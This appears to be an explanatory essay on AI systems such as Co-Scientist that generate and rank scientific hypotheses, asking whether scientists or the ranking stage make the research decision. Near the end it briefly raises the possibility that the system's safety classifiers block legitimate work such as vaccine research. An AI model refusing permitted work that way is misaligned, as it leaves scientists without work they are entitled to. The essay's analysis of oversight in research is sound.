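# Who makes the research decision when AI ranks and filters hypotheses

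## How AI research systems narrow many hypotheses to a shortlist

Several AI systems now write scientific hypotheses in bulk. They are usually sets of large language models (LLMs, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Gemini) running under different instructions. A scientist types in a research question, and the system searches the literature, drafts possible answers, criticises them and ranks them. The scientist reads the top of the list and decides what to try in the laboratory. Two of the best-documented systems are Co-Scientist, which Google built on its Gemini models, and Robin, from FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco. *Nature* published papers on both on 19 May 2026.

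In one test of Co-Scientist, the software ranked existing drugs as possible treatments for acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Expert oncologists received the thirty top-ranked ideas and selected five drugs for laboratory tests (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*). In *Co-Scientist* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the *Nature* paper, Google DeepMind says the system can explore "thousands of research directions", though this describes its general capacity rather than the number of ideas it considered in the leukaemia test. If a system considers thousands of ideas and a scientist picks from the top thirty, it is unclear which of them made the choice.

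### From research goal to experiment

The systems differ in detail but share a general plan, which an invented example can illustrate. A yeast biologist has two closely related strains. At 39 °C, one stops dividing while the other continues, and she wants to know why.

She begins by writing a **research goal**, the instruction that tells the system what to look for. She asks for explanations of the difference between the strains, each of which a small laboratory must be able to test within two months. Gottweis and colleagues say Co-Scientist accepts goals ranging from a simple statement to a document of tens of thousands of words or word-fragments, with hundreds of earlier papers attached. The software then turns the goal into a working plan, which includes the criteria for judging answers. The scientist supplies some of these criteria, and others are defaults. Unless told otherwise, Co-Scientist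 looks for hypotheses that fit the goal and are plausible, new, testable and safe. The criteria are therefore set before the system generates any hypotheses, and the scientist may have written only some of them.

Next, the system generates 120 explanations for the yeast biologist. Each is a **candidate**, meaning a hypothesis or proposal that the system has generated and could put forward for testing. One candidate is that a protein needed for cell division loses its shape in the heat in the first strain. Another is that the first strain's outer membrane becomes leaky. A third restates the protein idea in different words.

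A second set of prompts then has the model read each candidate as a referee would, looking for errors and conflicts with published work. This automated review removes forty of the yeast candidates, some because they contradict known measurements and others because they need an instrument the laboratory does not own. The software also merges twenty near-duplicates into the candidates they repeat, which leaves sixty.

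The system now ranks the sixty, generally with an **LLM judge**, a large language model prompted to score candidates or pick the better of two. Scoring one at a time is the simpler method. *TianJi* (2026) describes a system for atmospheric science in which one software agent scores every hypothesis for scientific soundness, rationality, novelty and effectiveness after each round of debate. Co-Scientist instead uses **pairwise comparison**, in which the judge picks the better of two candidates, and converts the results into Elo ratings, a scoring method borrowed from chess. Suppose the protein idea finishes third among the yeast candidates and the leaky membrane thirty-fourth.

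**Ranking stage** means all the automated steps that score, order or discard candidates before a person sees them. It includes the review that removed forty candidates and the merging that removed twenty, even though neither step ranked them, because the biologist no more reads a candidate that failed review than one in thirty-fourth place.

What she does read is the **shortlist**, here the top ten. The **cut-off** is the rank or score below which she does not see a candidate, so in this case it falls just after tenth place. A cut-off can be a setting in the software, or a colleague's decision about how many ideas to pass on. It can also be nothing more formal than the point at which a busy reader stops scrolling. Its position varies a lot in practice. The leukaemia specialists had thirty candidates in front of them. When the microbiologist José Penadés of Imperial College London asked Co-Scientist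 how a family of bacteria spreads antibiotic resistance, he got back five ranked explanations, according to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers. (The explanation in first place matched a result that his group had reached but not yet published.)

The biologist picks two of the ten hypotheses on her shortlist, the protein idea and the one ranked seventh. This is the **final selection**, the scientist's choice of which shortlisted hypotheses to test, and the experiments start after it.

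Real runs are less linear than this. Co-Scientist rewrites its highest-ranked hypotheses and enters the new versions in the contest, so early rankings affect which ideas exist later. Gottweis and colleagues also describe scientists refining the goal during a run, commenting on hypotheses and adding their own. In some designs, no human makes the final selection. In *TianJi*, an agent called the chief scientist screens the surviving hypotheses and chooses one. It is clear who chose in that case, but it is harder to say who chose when a person makes the final pick from a list that software has already cut.

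### Why rank at all

The yeast biologist could ask for all sixty surviving candidates, which might have taken an afternoon to generate, and test every one. If her laboratory can run two tests every two months, testing them all would take five years.

The ranking stage exists because hypotheses are easier to generate than to test, and this imbalance is much worse in some fields than in others. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts biomedicine with mathematics and program search, where a computer can check a candidate solution with negligible effort, often as soon as it appears. Methods that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have improved bounds on mathematical problems that had been open for decades. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive, and its result is only partly informative. Checking can therefore filter out failed proofs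 in mathematics, but where tests are expensive, as in biomedicine, something other than a test has to decide which candidates get tested.

Better equipment only partly eases this limit. Google DeepMind's essay notes that automated laboratories suit only some fields, are expensive to build and are still at an early stage, and that cell lines take as long to grow as ever. Gottweis and colleagues, who developed Co-Scientist, focused on a few medical problems when testing it because they considered large-scale experimental validation infeasible. Their leukaemia experiments used cell lines and deliberately simple, established methods, yet the first round covered only five drugs, three of which inhibited the cancer cells.

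Reading the candidates also takes time, though this gets less attention. A candidate from one of these systems can run to many pages of argument and citation, and Google DeepMind quotes Vivek Natarajan, one of Co-Scientist's leads, as saying that one hallucinated claim on page ten can invalidate the whole output. Finding that claim may take someone with deep expertise. A scientist who asked for the complete list, to be sure of making the choice herself, would face weeks of refereeing. The shortlist saves her reading time as well as bench time, but it saves reading time by keeping candidates out of her sight.

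Some survey evidence suggests that untested hypotheses are accumulating. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, combined a survey of scientists with 15 million Gemini interactions and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised AI models. Hall reports the survey figures in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Of 637 scientists, 41 percent said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44 percent said that their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages such as physical experiments and data collection. Among those who saved time with AI, 46 percent spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

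These numbers deserve some caution. The researchers recruited respondents through online panels, which, as Hall points out, may have over-represented frequent users of AI. The answers are scientists' impressions of their own work, and a backlog can grow for reasons unconnected with AI, such as a lost grant or a broken instrument. Two of the three organisations behind the study have an interest in the subject, since Google sells AI to scientists. The survey also did not examine whether the waiting hypotheses were any good. Mihai Codreanu acknowledges this to Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, though he suspects that many of them are worth considering. The survey does support the modest conclusion that a large minority of scientists who use AI have more ideas than they can test, and that this backlog is growing.

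Plausible hypotheses have to be ranked, whether by software or by people. In *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*, Ryan Cory-Wright, who works on optimisation and machine learning at Imperial College London, describes the bottleneck as moving from generating ideas to verifying and filtering them, though he is concerned mostly with verifying. Codreanu is optimistic that AI can also help with filtering. He suggests to Gamble that a scoring framework could rate each hypothesis on feasibility, novelty and expected value, but he sees deciding what to optimise as the difficult part. A hypothesis that is easy to test may add little to what people know, while an uncertain and expensive one may be worth far more if it holds up.

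The yeast example has the same problem. A ranking that rewards ease of testing might put the protein idea third and the leaky membrane thirty-fourth. A ranking that gives more weight to novelty could swap them, even with no new facts about yeast. The survey offers weak evidence that the weights might favor safer projects. About half of the respondents said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, although a majority also reported broader research agendas and greater ambition. The survey asked about AI use in general, so it cannot show that ranking systems in particular have this effect.

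Scientists can get suggestions about what to study from a general-purpose chatbot. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. When exploring research directions, these scientists often asked the AI to propose what to investigate. Once they were developing a specific research question, they typically supplied the idea themselves and asked for help refining or evaluating it. Systems like Co-Scientist add more suggestions and an explicit ranking that somebody can, at least in principle, inspect.

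### Where things stand in late 2026

Research partners used Co-Scientist for its first year, and it is now gradually opening to individuals. Google DeepMind said in May 2026 that it would offer the system through an experimental tool called Hypothesis Generation, one of three prototypes for researchers listed in Google's *Gemini for Science*. Individuals can fill in an interest form, but this does not guarantee access, according to the tool's help page, Google's *How to research with Hypothesis Generation*. Google Cloud's *Accelerate research and development with Co-Scientist agent* documents a separate version for companies. The drug maker Daiichi Sankyo, Bayer Crop Science and the US national laboratories have had previews. FutureHouse has gone further by making Robin's components openly available, according to Clinical Laboratory International.

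The systems are also becoming more involved in laboratory work. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (August 2026), Schmidgall and colleagues connected Co-Scientist to a semi-automated reactor that grows thin materials from gases, and used Co-Scientist to design a safe chemical route to one such material. Proposing an experiment and carrying it out used to be clearly separate jobs, with a person in between.

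The developers consistently say that scientists are in charge. Google DeepMind calls Co-Scientist a partner in research and not a replacement for expertise, and its announcement ends by noting that users "are responsible for any decisions they make using the outputs". According to Nature Asia, the Google and FutureHouse teams both emphasise that a scientist would always be in the loop. Outside descriptions mostly agree. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review of the field, credits expert scientists with guiding the leukaemia work and setting the priorities for the laboratory. Thakur (2026), in *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next*, writes that researchers set the objectives and decide which proposals deserve an experiment.

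Accounts of particular cases are less consistent about who made the selection. Gary Peltz of Stanford University used Co-Scientist to look for drugs against liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis. According to Google DeepMind's essay, Peltz picked two drugs and "Co-Scientist picked three"; neither of his worked in tests on human liver cells, and two of the system's did. Gottweis and colleagues describe the selection of the same three drugs differently. In their account, the system generated and ranked hypotheses about which regulators of gene activity to target, experts selected three from the top of the ranking, and the system identified drugs that act on those targets.

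Some people therefore say the scientists made the research decision, because they set the goal and picked each experiment before anyone ran it. Others say the ranking stage made it, because it had removed nearly all the alternatives before any scientist saw them.

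## What it means for a stage to make the choice

Both sides can be right, because people mean several things when they say that someone made a choice. Four of those meanings are useful here, and who made the choice in the yeast example depends on which meaning is used.

### Four criteria

Under the criterion of **formal authority**, whoever has the right to say no makes the choice. The biologist can refuse everything on the shortlist, and no experiment starts until she agrees, so by this criterion she chose. Formal authority is easy to establish, often from a job description or the terms of use, but it reveals little about how a decision came about. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew a related distinction in 1997 between formal authority and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls information and initiative. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this distinction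 to AI systems that advise managers, and argues that a system that proposes the options can acquire real authority even while managers keep the final sign-off. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) counts approval as substantive only if the person approving can inspect the evidence and the objections, request further checks, and genuinely override the recommendation.

By the **narrowing** criterion, the stage that removed most of the options made the choice. The ranking stage removed 110 of the 120 candidates, including twenty repeats, and the biologist removed eight of the remaining ten. The ranking stage therefore made the choice by this criterion. Counting removals is a crude measure, though, because removing forty hopeless ideas may matter less than removing one good one.

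Under **counterfactual dependence**, a stage makes the choice if replacing the person or model at that stage would change which experiments are run. Suppose a colleague, given the same ten candidates, would also have picked the protein idea but would have paired it with the second-ranked candidate instead of the seventh. Then the test of the seventh-ranked candidate depends on the biologist. Now suppose a different LLM judge would have swapped the protein idea with the leaky membrane in the ranking. The biologist would never have seen the protein idea, so its test depends on the judge. Experiments are needed to measure how much each matters in a real laboratory. If every competent biologist would have picked the protein idea, replacing this one would change nothing, so the criterion implies that she didn't choose it, which seems odd.

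The last criterion is **reasons**, meaning whose standards the result reflects. The biologist can explain why she preferred the protein idea to the eight candidates she turned down, but her only reason for not testing the leaky membrane idea is that it was not on her list. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) defends a similar standard for human direction of research. It argues that people should set the standards for judging AI proposals, endorse what they adopt for reasons they can state, and keep real authority to reject proposals. The verdict on the yeast case is mixed because the biologist wrote some of the criteria and the software supplied the others.

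Which criterion to use depends on why someone is asking. A safety committee looking for a responsible person needs the criterion of formal authority. Someone who wants to know whether the scientist's judgement contributed to a discovery needs the criteria of counterfactual dependence and reasons, because the committee's records won't show this.

### A gatekeeper and three options

The disagreement is easier to see with three options than with 120. A chooser prefers A to B and B to C, but a gatekeeper shows her only B and C. She compares them freely, with accurate information about both, and picks B.

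The chooser has formal authority, since she could have refused both B and C. She and the gatekeeper narrowed the options equally, because the gatekeeper removed A and she removed C. The outcome also depends on both of them. If the gatekeeper had shown her all three options, she would have picked A, and a chooser with the opposite taste would have picked C. Her standards explain why B beat C but not why B beat A, because by those standards A was better. The answer to "who chose B?" therefore depends on which alternative B is compared with.

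With a list of two, the gatekeeper can get her to choose A or B but never C, because she prefers both A and B to C. The gatekeeper doesn't need a bad motive to affect her choice. If a clerical error had removed A, she would still have ended up with B, and she could not have told from the list that A was missing.

Political scientists studied this problem long before AI ranked hypotheses. In the 1950s and early 1960s, sociologists who studied American towns repeatedly found that a few people held power, while political scientists found that many people shared it. Bachrach and Baratz (1962), in *Two Faces of Power*, argued that both camps' assumptions had predetermined their conclusions. They held that people exercise power both through open decisions and by confining decisions to "safe" issues, a practice they later called nondecision-making. A researcher who records only who wins each vote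 will miss nondecision-making, much as someone who watches only the biologist's final selection will miss the leaky membrane.

The concept of a "nondecision" fits a ranking stage imperfectly. Debnam (1975) objected in *Nondecisions and Power* that the term conflates covert control by particular people with a general bias in how a community operates. A ranking stage usually resembles the general bias. Nobody at Google decided to suppress explanations involving leaky membranes, and if the model judging hypotheses undervalues them, the cause may be a default criterion or a tendency it acquired in training. This still narrows the set of hypotheses, but it is harder to call it someone's choice.

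Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modeled control of the agenda mathematically. An agency that wants to spend as much as possible proposes a budget, and voters can only accept it or fall back on a default. For example, a voter whose ideal budget is 100 and who dislikes overspending and underspending equally will accept anything up to 120 if the fallback is 80, and anything up to 160 if it is 40. The further the fallback is below her ideal, the more power the agency has, and a fallback at or above her ideal gives it none. Romer and Rosenthal saw a possible test in Oregon, where school boards needed voters' approval for budgets above a statutory amount. That amount grew by 6 percent a year from a base tied to each district's spending in 1916, so the fallback varied widely between districts for reasons the boards could not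 control.

A scientist has a fallback too. If the biologist already has three good ideas of her own, a disappointing shortlist costs her little. If her grant ends in four months and she has none, she may test the best of whatever she gets. The shortlist and her formal authority are the same in both cases, but the ranking stage has more influence in the second. (The comparison has a limit, since Romer and Rosenthal's agency knows what voters want and exploits it, and a ranking stage need not do either.)

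The chooser's foresight also matters. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* reports that in much of the theoretical literature, an agenda setter has near-dictatorial influence when everyone votes sincerely and considerably less when people vote strategically. It then argues that the setter's influence over strategic voters grows again once the theory allows for the kinds of agenda that legislatures really use. These results are about group voting, so they do not transfer directly to one scientist choosing from a list. Still, a biologist needs to know that the judge marks down expensive ideas before she can reword her research goal to compensate.

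### Ranking decides what to pursue

A ranking stage influences only part of scientific work, and philosophers have terms for the different parts. *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* (Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao, 2026) distinguishes three: generating ideas, pursuing them (deciding which to work on), and accepting them as established knowledge. The philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished pursuit from acceptance in 1977. Scientists who accept a theory treat it as if it were true, but to pursue one they need only think it worth the work.

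**Pursuit-worthiness** is how much a hypothesis deserves to be worked on, which can differ sharply from how likely it is to be true. *Scientific Promise* (Fischer, 2026) gives the example of Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's early proposal that bacteria cause peptic ulcers. Scientists had no good grounds to accept it at the time, because much of the research favoured the rival theory that acid was the cause, but it had considerable promise as a line of research. John Dalton's atomic theory was in a similar position. It had serious problems, while the established theory of chemical affinities had a century of support. But Dalton's theory predicted that substances combine in fixed ratios, which gave chemists a great deal to measure.

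*Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) holds that one project is more worth pursuing than another if it offers a better trade-off between what scientists can expect to learn and the costs of the work. Suppose the protein idea has a 60 percent chance of being right and would take two weeks to test, while the leaky membrane has a 15 percent chance, would take four weeks, and would teach the biologist twelve times as much if it held up. If the value of confirming the protein idea is 1, its expected gain is 0.6 over two weeks, or 0.3 a week. The leaky membrane's is 0.15 × 12 = 1.8 over four weeks, or 0.45 a week, so the less probable hypothesis is the better use of her time. Duerr and Fischer do not think real cases usually reduce to such sums. They leave the weighing to competent evaluators, who must compare virtues such as explanatory power and coherence consistently from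 case to case.

The ranking stage does this sort of weighing. Apart from any rewriting, it comes after hypotheses are generated and before any experiment, so it adds no new measurements that could help establish a hypothesis. It orders the candidates by priority, which is a comparative judgement of pursuit-worthiness whether or not the prompt uses that term.

Ting and colleagues suggest that pursuit may be where AI's impact is "most profound and least examined". They wrote this in a short essay that followed a workshop of astronomers, philosophers and others, and did not survey the literature to establish it. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce thought that there are so many hypotheses, and that they take so many resources to test, that economy should outweigh every other consideration in choosing among them. Ting and colleagues argue that if AI makes some kinds of work much easier, scientists'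 largely unspoken criteria may drift towards favouring that work without anyone deliberating about it. This worry is different from the one about shortlists.

One advantage of an LLM judge is that somebody has to write down at least part of what it should reward. A colleague can examine that prompt more easily than a professor's taste, but the prompt doesn't show how the model will interpret a word like "novel".

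### The case that the ranking stage chooses

*Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026), a study of hiring, gives the most direct argument. It examines an AI recruitment tool that a Swedish-led audit was assessing for a municipality, and traces who would make which decision under three ways of using the tool. In the lightest version, the software checks only mandatory requirements, and recruiters and managers assess everyone who passes. In the middle version, the software interviews and scores the applicants, and recruiters and managers meet to discuss them using its ranking. In the heaviest version, there is no meeting, and applicants ranked above a threshold go on to human interviews while the rest are rejected.

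In the heaviest version, no human assessor sees anyone below the threshold, so the software alone judges them. Brännström and colleagues accept that the later human judgement is genuine, but it covers only the people the software let through. The yeast biologist was in the same position with hypotheses. She exercised real judgement over the ten candidates that reached her, but had no chance to judge the leaky-membrane hypothesis.

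A complete list may not solve the problem. In the middle version, every applicant reaches the meeting, but the participants have no scores of their own to bring to it. They can accept the software's order without effort, but to change it they have to go through each applicant's detailed results. Brännström and colleagues expect this to encourage deference to the ranking. A biologist who received all sixty surviving candidates in ranked order might defer in the same way.

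The municipality had not yet installed the tool, so these conclusions are about the structure of the process, not how people were observed to behave. Brännström also co-owns the firm that carried out the paid assessment. The lack of observations hardly matters for the heaviest version, since nobody can weigh a candidate they never see, but it matters a good deal for the middle one, because deference is a behaviour. The two settings also differ morally, because a rejected applicant has a claim to fair treatment and a rejected hypothesis does not. When a hypothesis is rejected, the biologist loses a chance to learn something and some control over her own research.

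A second argument starts from DeBardeleben's (2026) observation, in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, that selection occurs twice when machines produce hypotheses in bulk. An early selection divides computing among searches, simulations and analyses. A later one sends a small fraction of the proposals to experimental facilities or human review. People tend to focus on the later selection because beam time and laboratory benches are expensive. Mistakes in the early one seem minor because they waste only computing.

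They may still do harm by leaving some ideas undeveloped. DeBardeleben compares the danger to a failure of genetic algorithms, programs that search for solutions by breeding the best ones so far. If the program discards alternatives too soon, all its candidates converge on one mediocre design. A ranked list can fail in the same way even when each item looks sensible, because all the items may share one mistaken assumption. Ten shortlisted explanations might all assume that the yeast's problem lies in its proteins. The biologist would then be choosing among explanations that all rest on a decision the system made much earlier.

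DeBardeleben says the experts who worked with Co-Scientist still chose what received laboratory time, and he does not conclude that machines have taken over the choice. His account is compatible with the argument, since those experts made the last selection but software shaped what reached them.

### Replies on behalf of the scientist

One reply is that scientists set the goal and the criteria, so the ranking only applies their choices. The hiring study partly supports this. The municipality and the supplier were to write the interview template together, and Brännström and colleagues say that the template primarily determines what the system does at every stage. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) makes a similar point about battery research. In its example, a system that optimises how well a material conducts ions, but ignores how easily a factory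 could make or recycle it, reflects a human choice.

The reply works when a criterion the scientist wrote explains the exclusion. If the review drops a yeast candidate because it needs an instrument the biologist does not own, it is applying her standard of what a small laboratory can test. By the criterion of reasons, the exclusion is hers even though she never saw the candidate. But sixty candidates survived the review, and her goal did not determine which ten to show. That depended on default criteria and how the model interpreted them. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) argues that in schools, workplaces and welfare agencies, authority often begins before any final decision, when merit is turned into a score and need into a predicted cost. Turning "worth testing" into a rating is the same kind of conversion.

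*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* argues that AI tools push researchers towards quantifiable problems, so a scientist may set a goal partly because the software can handle it. Fischer notes that a project may be worth pursuing for a research community but not for an individual with particular training and equipment. A judge given only what the biologist typed may therefore produce a ranking that suits the field but not her.

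Scientists can also add their own ideas, as Gottweis and colleagues describe them doing with Co-Scientist. In the three-option example, the gatekeeper achieves nothing by hiding A if the chooser already has A in mind. But scientists use these systems largely to get ideas they would not have had, and they cannot add back an idea that has never occurred to them. The ideas they do add may also resemble their existing work. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that respondents in four fields were more willing to pursue AI-generated hypotheses that resembled their own work, which they also tended to rate as more feasible and less novel. This is stated willingness to pursue AI-generated ideas, so it is only indirect evidence about the ideas scientists would contribute themselves. If a scientist's idea enters the same contest as the other candidates, it is also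 ranked by the same judge.

It is harder to answer the reply that scientists have always relied on others to filter their options. A doctoral student reads two hundred papers and brings her supervisor five. Editors reject most of what reaches them, and grant panels turn down projects that nobody then carries out. Tan (2025), in *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists*, describes science as a series of allocations, in which funders choose proposals and scientists choose ideas, hypotheses and even which papers to read. Tan expects AI to push scientists further towards selecting and evaluating. If the supervisor who picks one of her student's five papers has chosen what to work on, it seems arbitrary to deny that a biologist who picks two hypotheses out of ten has also chosen.

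Narrowing a scientist's options does not by itself settle who made the choice, since otherwise hardly any scientist would ever have chosen anything. But people ordinarily give a filter a share of the choice when it is powerful enough. They readily say, for example, that a grant panel decided which projects went ahead, although the applicants thought of the projects and could have withdrawn them.

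An LLM judge is also not quite like a student. Heidari and Mohseni reply to the delegation argument that when scientists depend on a human expert, someone in the community still understands the matter, and others can question that person and hold them to account. Their objection concerns AI output that no human understands, and scientists can usually understand a readable list of hypotheses. But their point about questioning still applies. A supervisor can ask a student what they left out and why, and can send them back to look again. A system that keeps its rejected candidates and the judge's comments allows something similar, so how much it differs from a student in this respect depends on its design. Accountability is harder to build in, because current AI systems have no reputation at stake in their rankings, though their developers can answer for them.

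Trust also needs a basis. *Behavioural feasible set* cites a result from the economics of organisations that delegation is efficient only when the agent's preferences are close enough to those of the person delegating. A supervisor learns over several years whether her student's sense of a good problem matches her own, and she helps to form it. The biologist may have started using her LLM judge that morning, so she may have had little chance to learn whether its rankings match her own judgement.

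Human reviewers also disagree with one another, which gives rejected ideas a second chance. An author can send a rejected paper to another journal, and a project that one panel turns down may appeal to the next. If thousands of laboratories use the same model to rank hypotheses, a kind of hypothesis that it underrates could fall below the cut-off in all of them. DeBardeleben suggests using several models on the same problem, preferably with different starting assumptions, but he warns that their agreement would be weak evidence if they share training data and tend to make the same errors.

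## Tracing where candidates are dropped in Co-Scientist and Robin

To apply any of these arguments to a real system, we need to know what happened to its candidates. We can trace this with a funnel, which lists, in order, every step between the research goal and the experiment that can remove, demote or rewrite a candidate.

### How to draw the funnel

Each step has its own row, which starts with the number of candidates that went in and the number that came out. In the yeast example, the counts run from 120 to 80, 60, 10 and finally 2. The row then records what happened to the candidates that did not advance. A step may remove them from consideration or only demote them, leaving them on file at a lower rank, where a scientist with the full list could still find them. Rewriting is harder to classify because some systems overwrite the original and others keep it beside the new version.

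Recording who controlled a removal often requires naming both whoever set the rule and whoever applied it. The automated review of the yeast candidates removed some because they needed an instrument the laboratory did not own. The model applied that rule, but the rule came from the biologist's requirement. The review removed others because they contradicted known measurements, following a software default. A row labelled only "automated review, forty removed" hides this difference, so it is worth splitting in two.

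The last entry records whether anyone can see the rejected candidates later, because a scientist can overrule a rejection only if she can find out about it. She may be able to open them in the software, they may be in a log that only the developers can see, or nobody may have kept them.

Some candidates never enter the funnel because the goal or an early ranking steered the system away from writing them. Nobody can count these candidates, but the funnel can show which steps steered the system. It also helps to note each row's source, because a log records what happened in a run, while a paper or prompt describes what the designers intended, and the two can differ.

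### Co-Scientist's route from goal to overview

*Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025), a preprint that appeared fifteen months before the *Nature* paper, describes the system step by step. In this version, each agent is a copy of Gemini 2.0 with its own prompt, and a supervisor agent assigns the tasks.

When the software turns the scientist's goal into a working plan, it includes a setting for whether to propose only new hypotheses. With that setting on, a later review can reject an idea because somebody has already published it, even if nobody has tested it. The scientist can customise the criteria, so she controls this step if she checks them. Otherwise, the model sets them based on its interpretation of her goal.

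The supervisor then divides computing resources among the agents. It tracks how well different ways of producing hypotheses are working, gives more weight to some, and determines when the run ends. These steps affect which candidates the system produces, but they don't reject any.

New hypotheses first go through a quick review to discard those that are flawed, unoriginal, unsafe or otherwise unsuitable. The reviewing agent has no web search at this stage, so it relies on what the model learned in training. In the *Nature* paper, Gottweis and colleagues tested the agent with and without search on correct ideas that had already been published, which should have scored low for novelty. The average novelty score was 2.38 out of 10 with search and 6.14 without it. Search also raised the average correctness score from 7.4 to 8.46.

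An agent without search therefore tends to let old ideas through as new. This does little harm, because the next review does use search. Marking down a correct idea is more serious, since a candidate that fails the initial review gets no further hearing. There is little evidence on how often that happens. The reported figures are average scores, not counts of discarded ideas. On GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, search barely improved the agent's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. (The measure, on which 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.643 to 0.651.)

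Hypotheses that pass go on to a full review with a literature search. A deeper check breaks a hypothesis into its assumptions, breaks those into smaller ones, and examines each separately. If an assumption is false, the agent judges whether the hypothesis depends on it. A hypothesis may be filtered out for a fundamental error, while a lesser error can be repaired later. Under the default criteria, a hypothesis may contradict established knowledge if its text states and justifies the contradiction. Whether an idea like Marshall and Warren's about ulcers would pass depends largely on how generously the model applies this allowance.

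The reviews also depend on what the system can read. In the *Nature* paper, Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that Co-Scientist relies on open-access literature, can miss critical work behind paywalls, and lacks access to negative results. A candidate might therefore fail review because its best support is behind a paywall. The row for this step should list the sources the review could search, since a scientist who sees only the verdict can't tell which sources were unavailable.

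Another agent groups similar hypotheses and identifies duplicates. The pairwise comparisons then take the form of a tournament, which demotes candidates but removes none.

The agent that rewrites the top-ranked hypotheses can improve, simplify or combine them, but it leaves the originals unchanged. Gottweis and colleagues chose this design to protect good hypotheses from bad revisions. It should also make the rewriting easier to audit, because the originals remain available for comparison. However, an original can still drop from the top ranks if hypotheses derived from it rank higher.

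Another agent looks for criticisms that recur across the reviews and tournament debates, and the system adds its summary to the other agents' prompts. The preprint gives the example of drugs for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control muscles. Perhaps 90 percent of reviews would mention that a proposed drug has trouble passing from the blood into the brain. After the summary is added, all later reviews would address the problem. This is useful when the criticism is right, but a mistaken criticism would spread in the same way. The funnel should therefore record these summaries as well as the individual reviews.

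The same agent also condenses the top-ranked hypotheses into a research overview for the scientist, with suggested areas of work and experiments in each.

### Where a scientist can step in

Scientists can intervene in Co-Scientist in five ways: writing the goal (which can direct the system to a particular collection of papers), revising the goal during the run, reviewing hypotheses, entering their own, and choosing from the final list and overview.

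Only the first and last of these are necessary. Gottweis and colleagues report that in one leukaemia task, a search for drug combinations, an expert clinician spent less than an hour on the prompt, and the final review and selection took about three hours. Experts spent a similar amount of time on the liver and antibiotic-resistance tasks. A scientist who works this way might not read any hypotheses until the ranking has ended.

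None of the five is specifically for reinstating a rejected hypothesis. A scientist could enter the rejected idea again as her own, but she would have to know about it first, and it is unclear how easily she could find out. Scientists can review hypotheses during a run, so they can evidently see some before the final list appears. The system also stores a record of its state, partly so that it can restart after a failure. But the *Nature* paper's description of what the scientist receives at the end mentions only the ranked list and the overview. Outsiders have less information, because the paper's public datasets do not include those from the three laboratory studies.

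### What had changed by 2026

Google DeepMind said in its May 2026 announcement that Co-Scientist used most of its computing to verify hypotheses. By then, the system could consult the web, ChEMBL (a database of drug-like molecules) and UniProt (a database of proteins). More checking gives the system more chances to reject a candidate, though presumably for better reasons.

The company had also added safety classifiers after evaluations of whether people could misuse the system for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear purposes. The classifiers flag unethical research goals and limit the unsafe information that reaches users. They act at both ends of the funnel, since they can stop a goal before the system writes anything and hold back material afterwards. Gottweis and colleagues found that the system passed every check in an early safety test with 1,200 deliberately dangerous goals.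 Because all the goals were dangerous, the test could not measure how often such filters block legitimate work, for example on a vaccine.

In August 2026, Schmidgall and colleagues connected Co-Scientist to a semi-automated reactor, which extends the funnel into the laboratory. Tracing candidates through a set-up like that requires extra rows for what the equipment can do, what is safe to run, and whether a person approves each experiment before the reactor starts. Without that approval, there may be no final selection by a scientist.

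The published laboratory selections came from a version of Co-Scientist built on Gemini 2.0. Gottweis and colleagues say the same agents can run on newer models, which they expect to produce better hypotheses. A newer model could also rank the same candidates differently, so a description of the funnel should include the model as well as the system.

### What the experts selected from Co-Scientist's lists

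The widest search covered 2,300 approved drugs and 33 types of cancer, or 75,900 possible pairs. The research team kept a pair only if it scored at least 4 out of 5 in Co-Scientist's review and at least 0.99 out of 1 on the Cancer Dependency Map, a public resource on which genes cancer cells need to survive.

Gottweis and colleagues describe the second score as a sanity check to remove obviously incorrect candidates, and say it is unlikely to predict whether a drug works. A threshold of 0.99 is demanding for a sanity check. It could exclude, for example, a drug that slows a cancer by acting on the tissue around it, because such a drug need not target a gene that the cancer cells depend on. People set both thresholds, so these rows are under human control, but people can set a threshold without reading any of the candidates it excludes.

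Before six cancer specialists rated the resulting proposals, an expert oncologist removed those that seemed clinically implausible, had little chance of reaching patients, or fell outside the raters' expertise. One of the exclusions was pamidronate, a drug that protects bone. Patients whose cancer had spread to their bones did better on it, but mainly because it reduced fractures and other bone complications, with little sign that it acted on the cancer. The specialists then rated 78 proposals, mostly favourably. The preprint acknowledges that the pre-screening may partly explain the high ratings, so they can't be credited to Co-Scientist's filtering alone.

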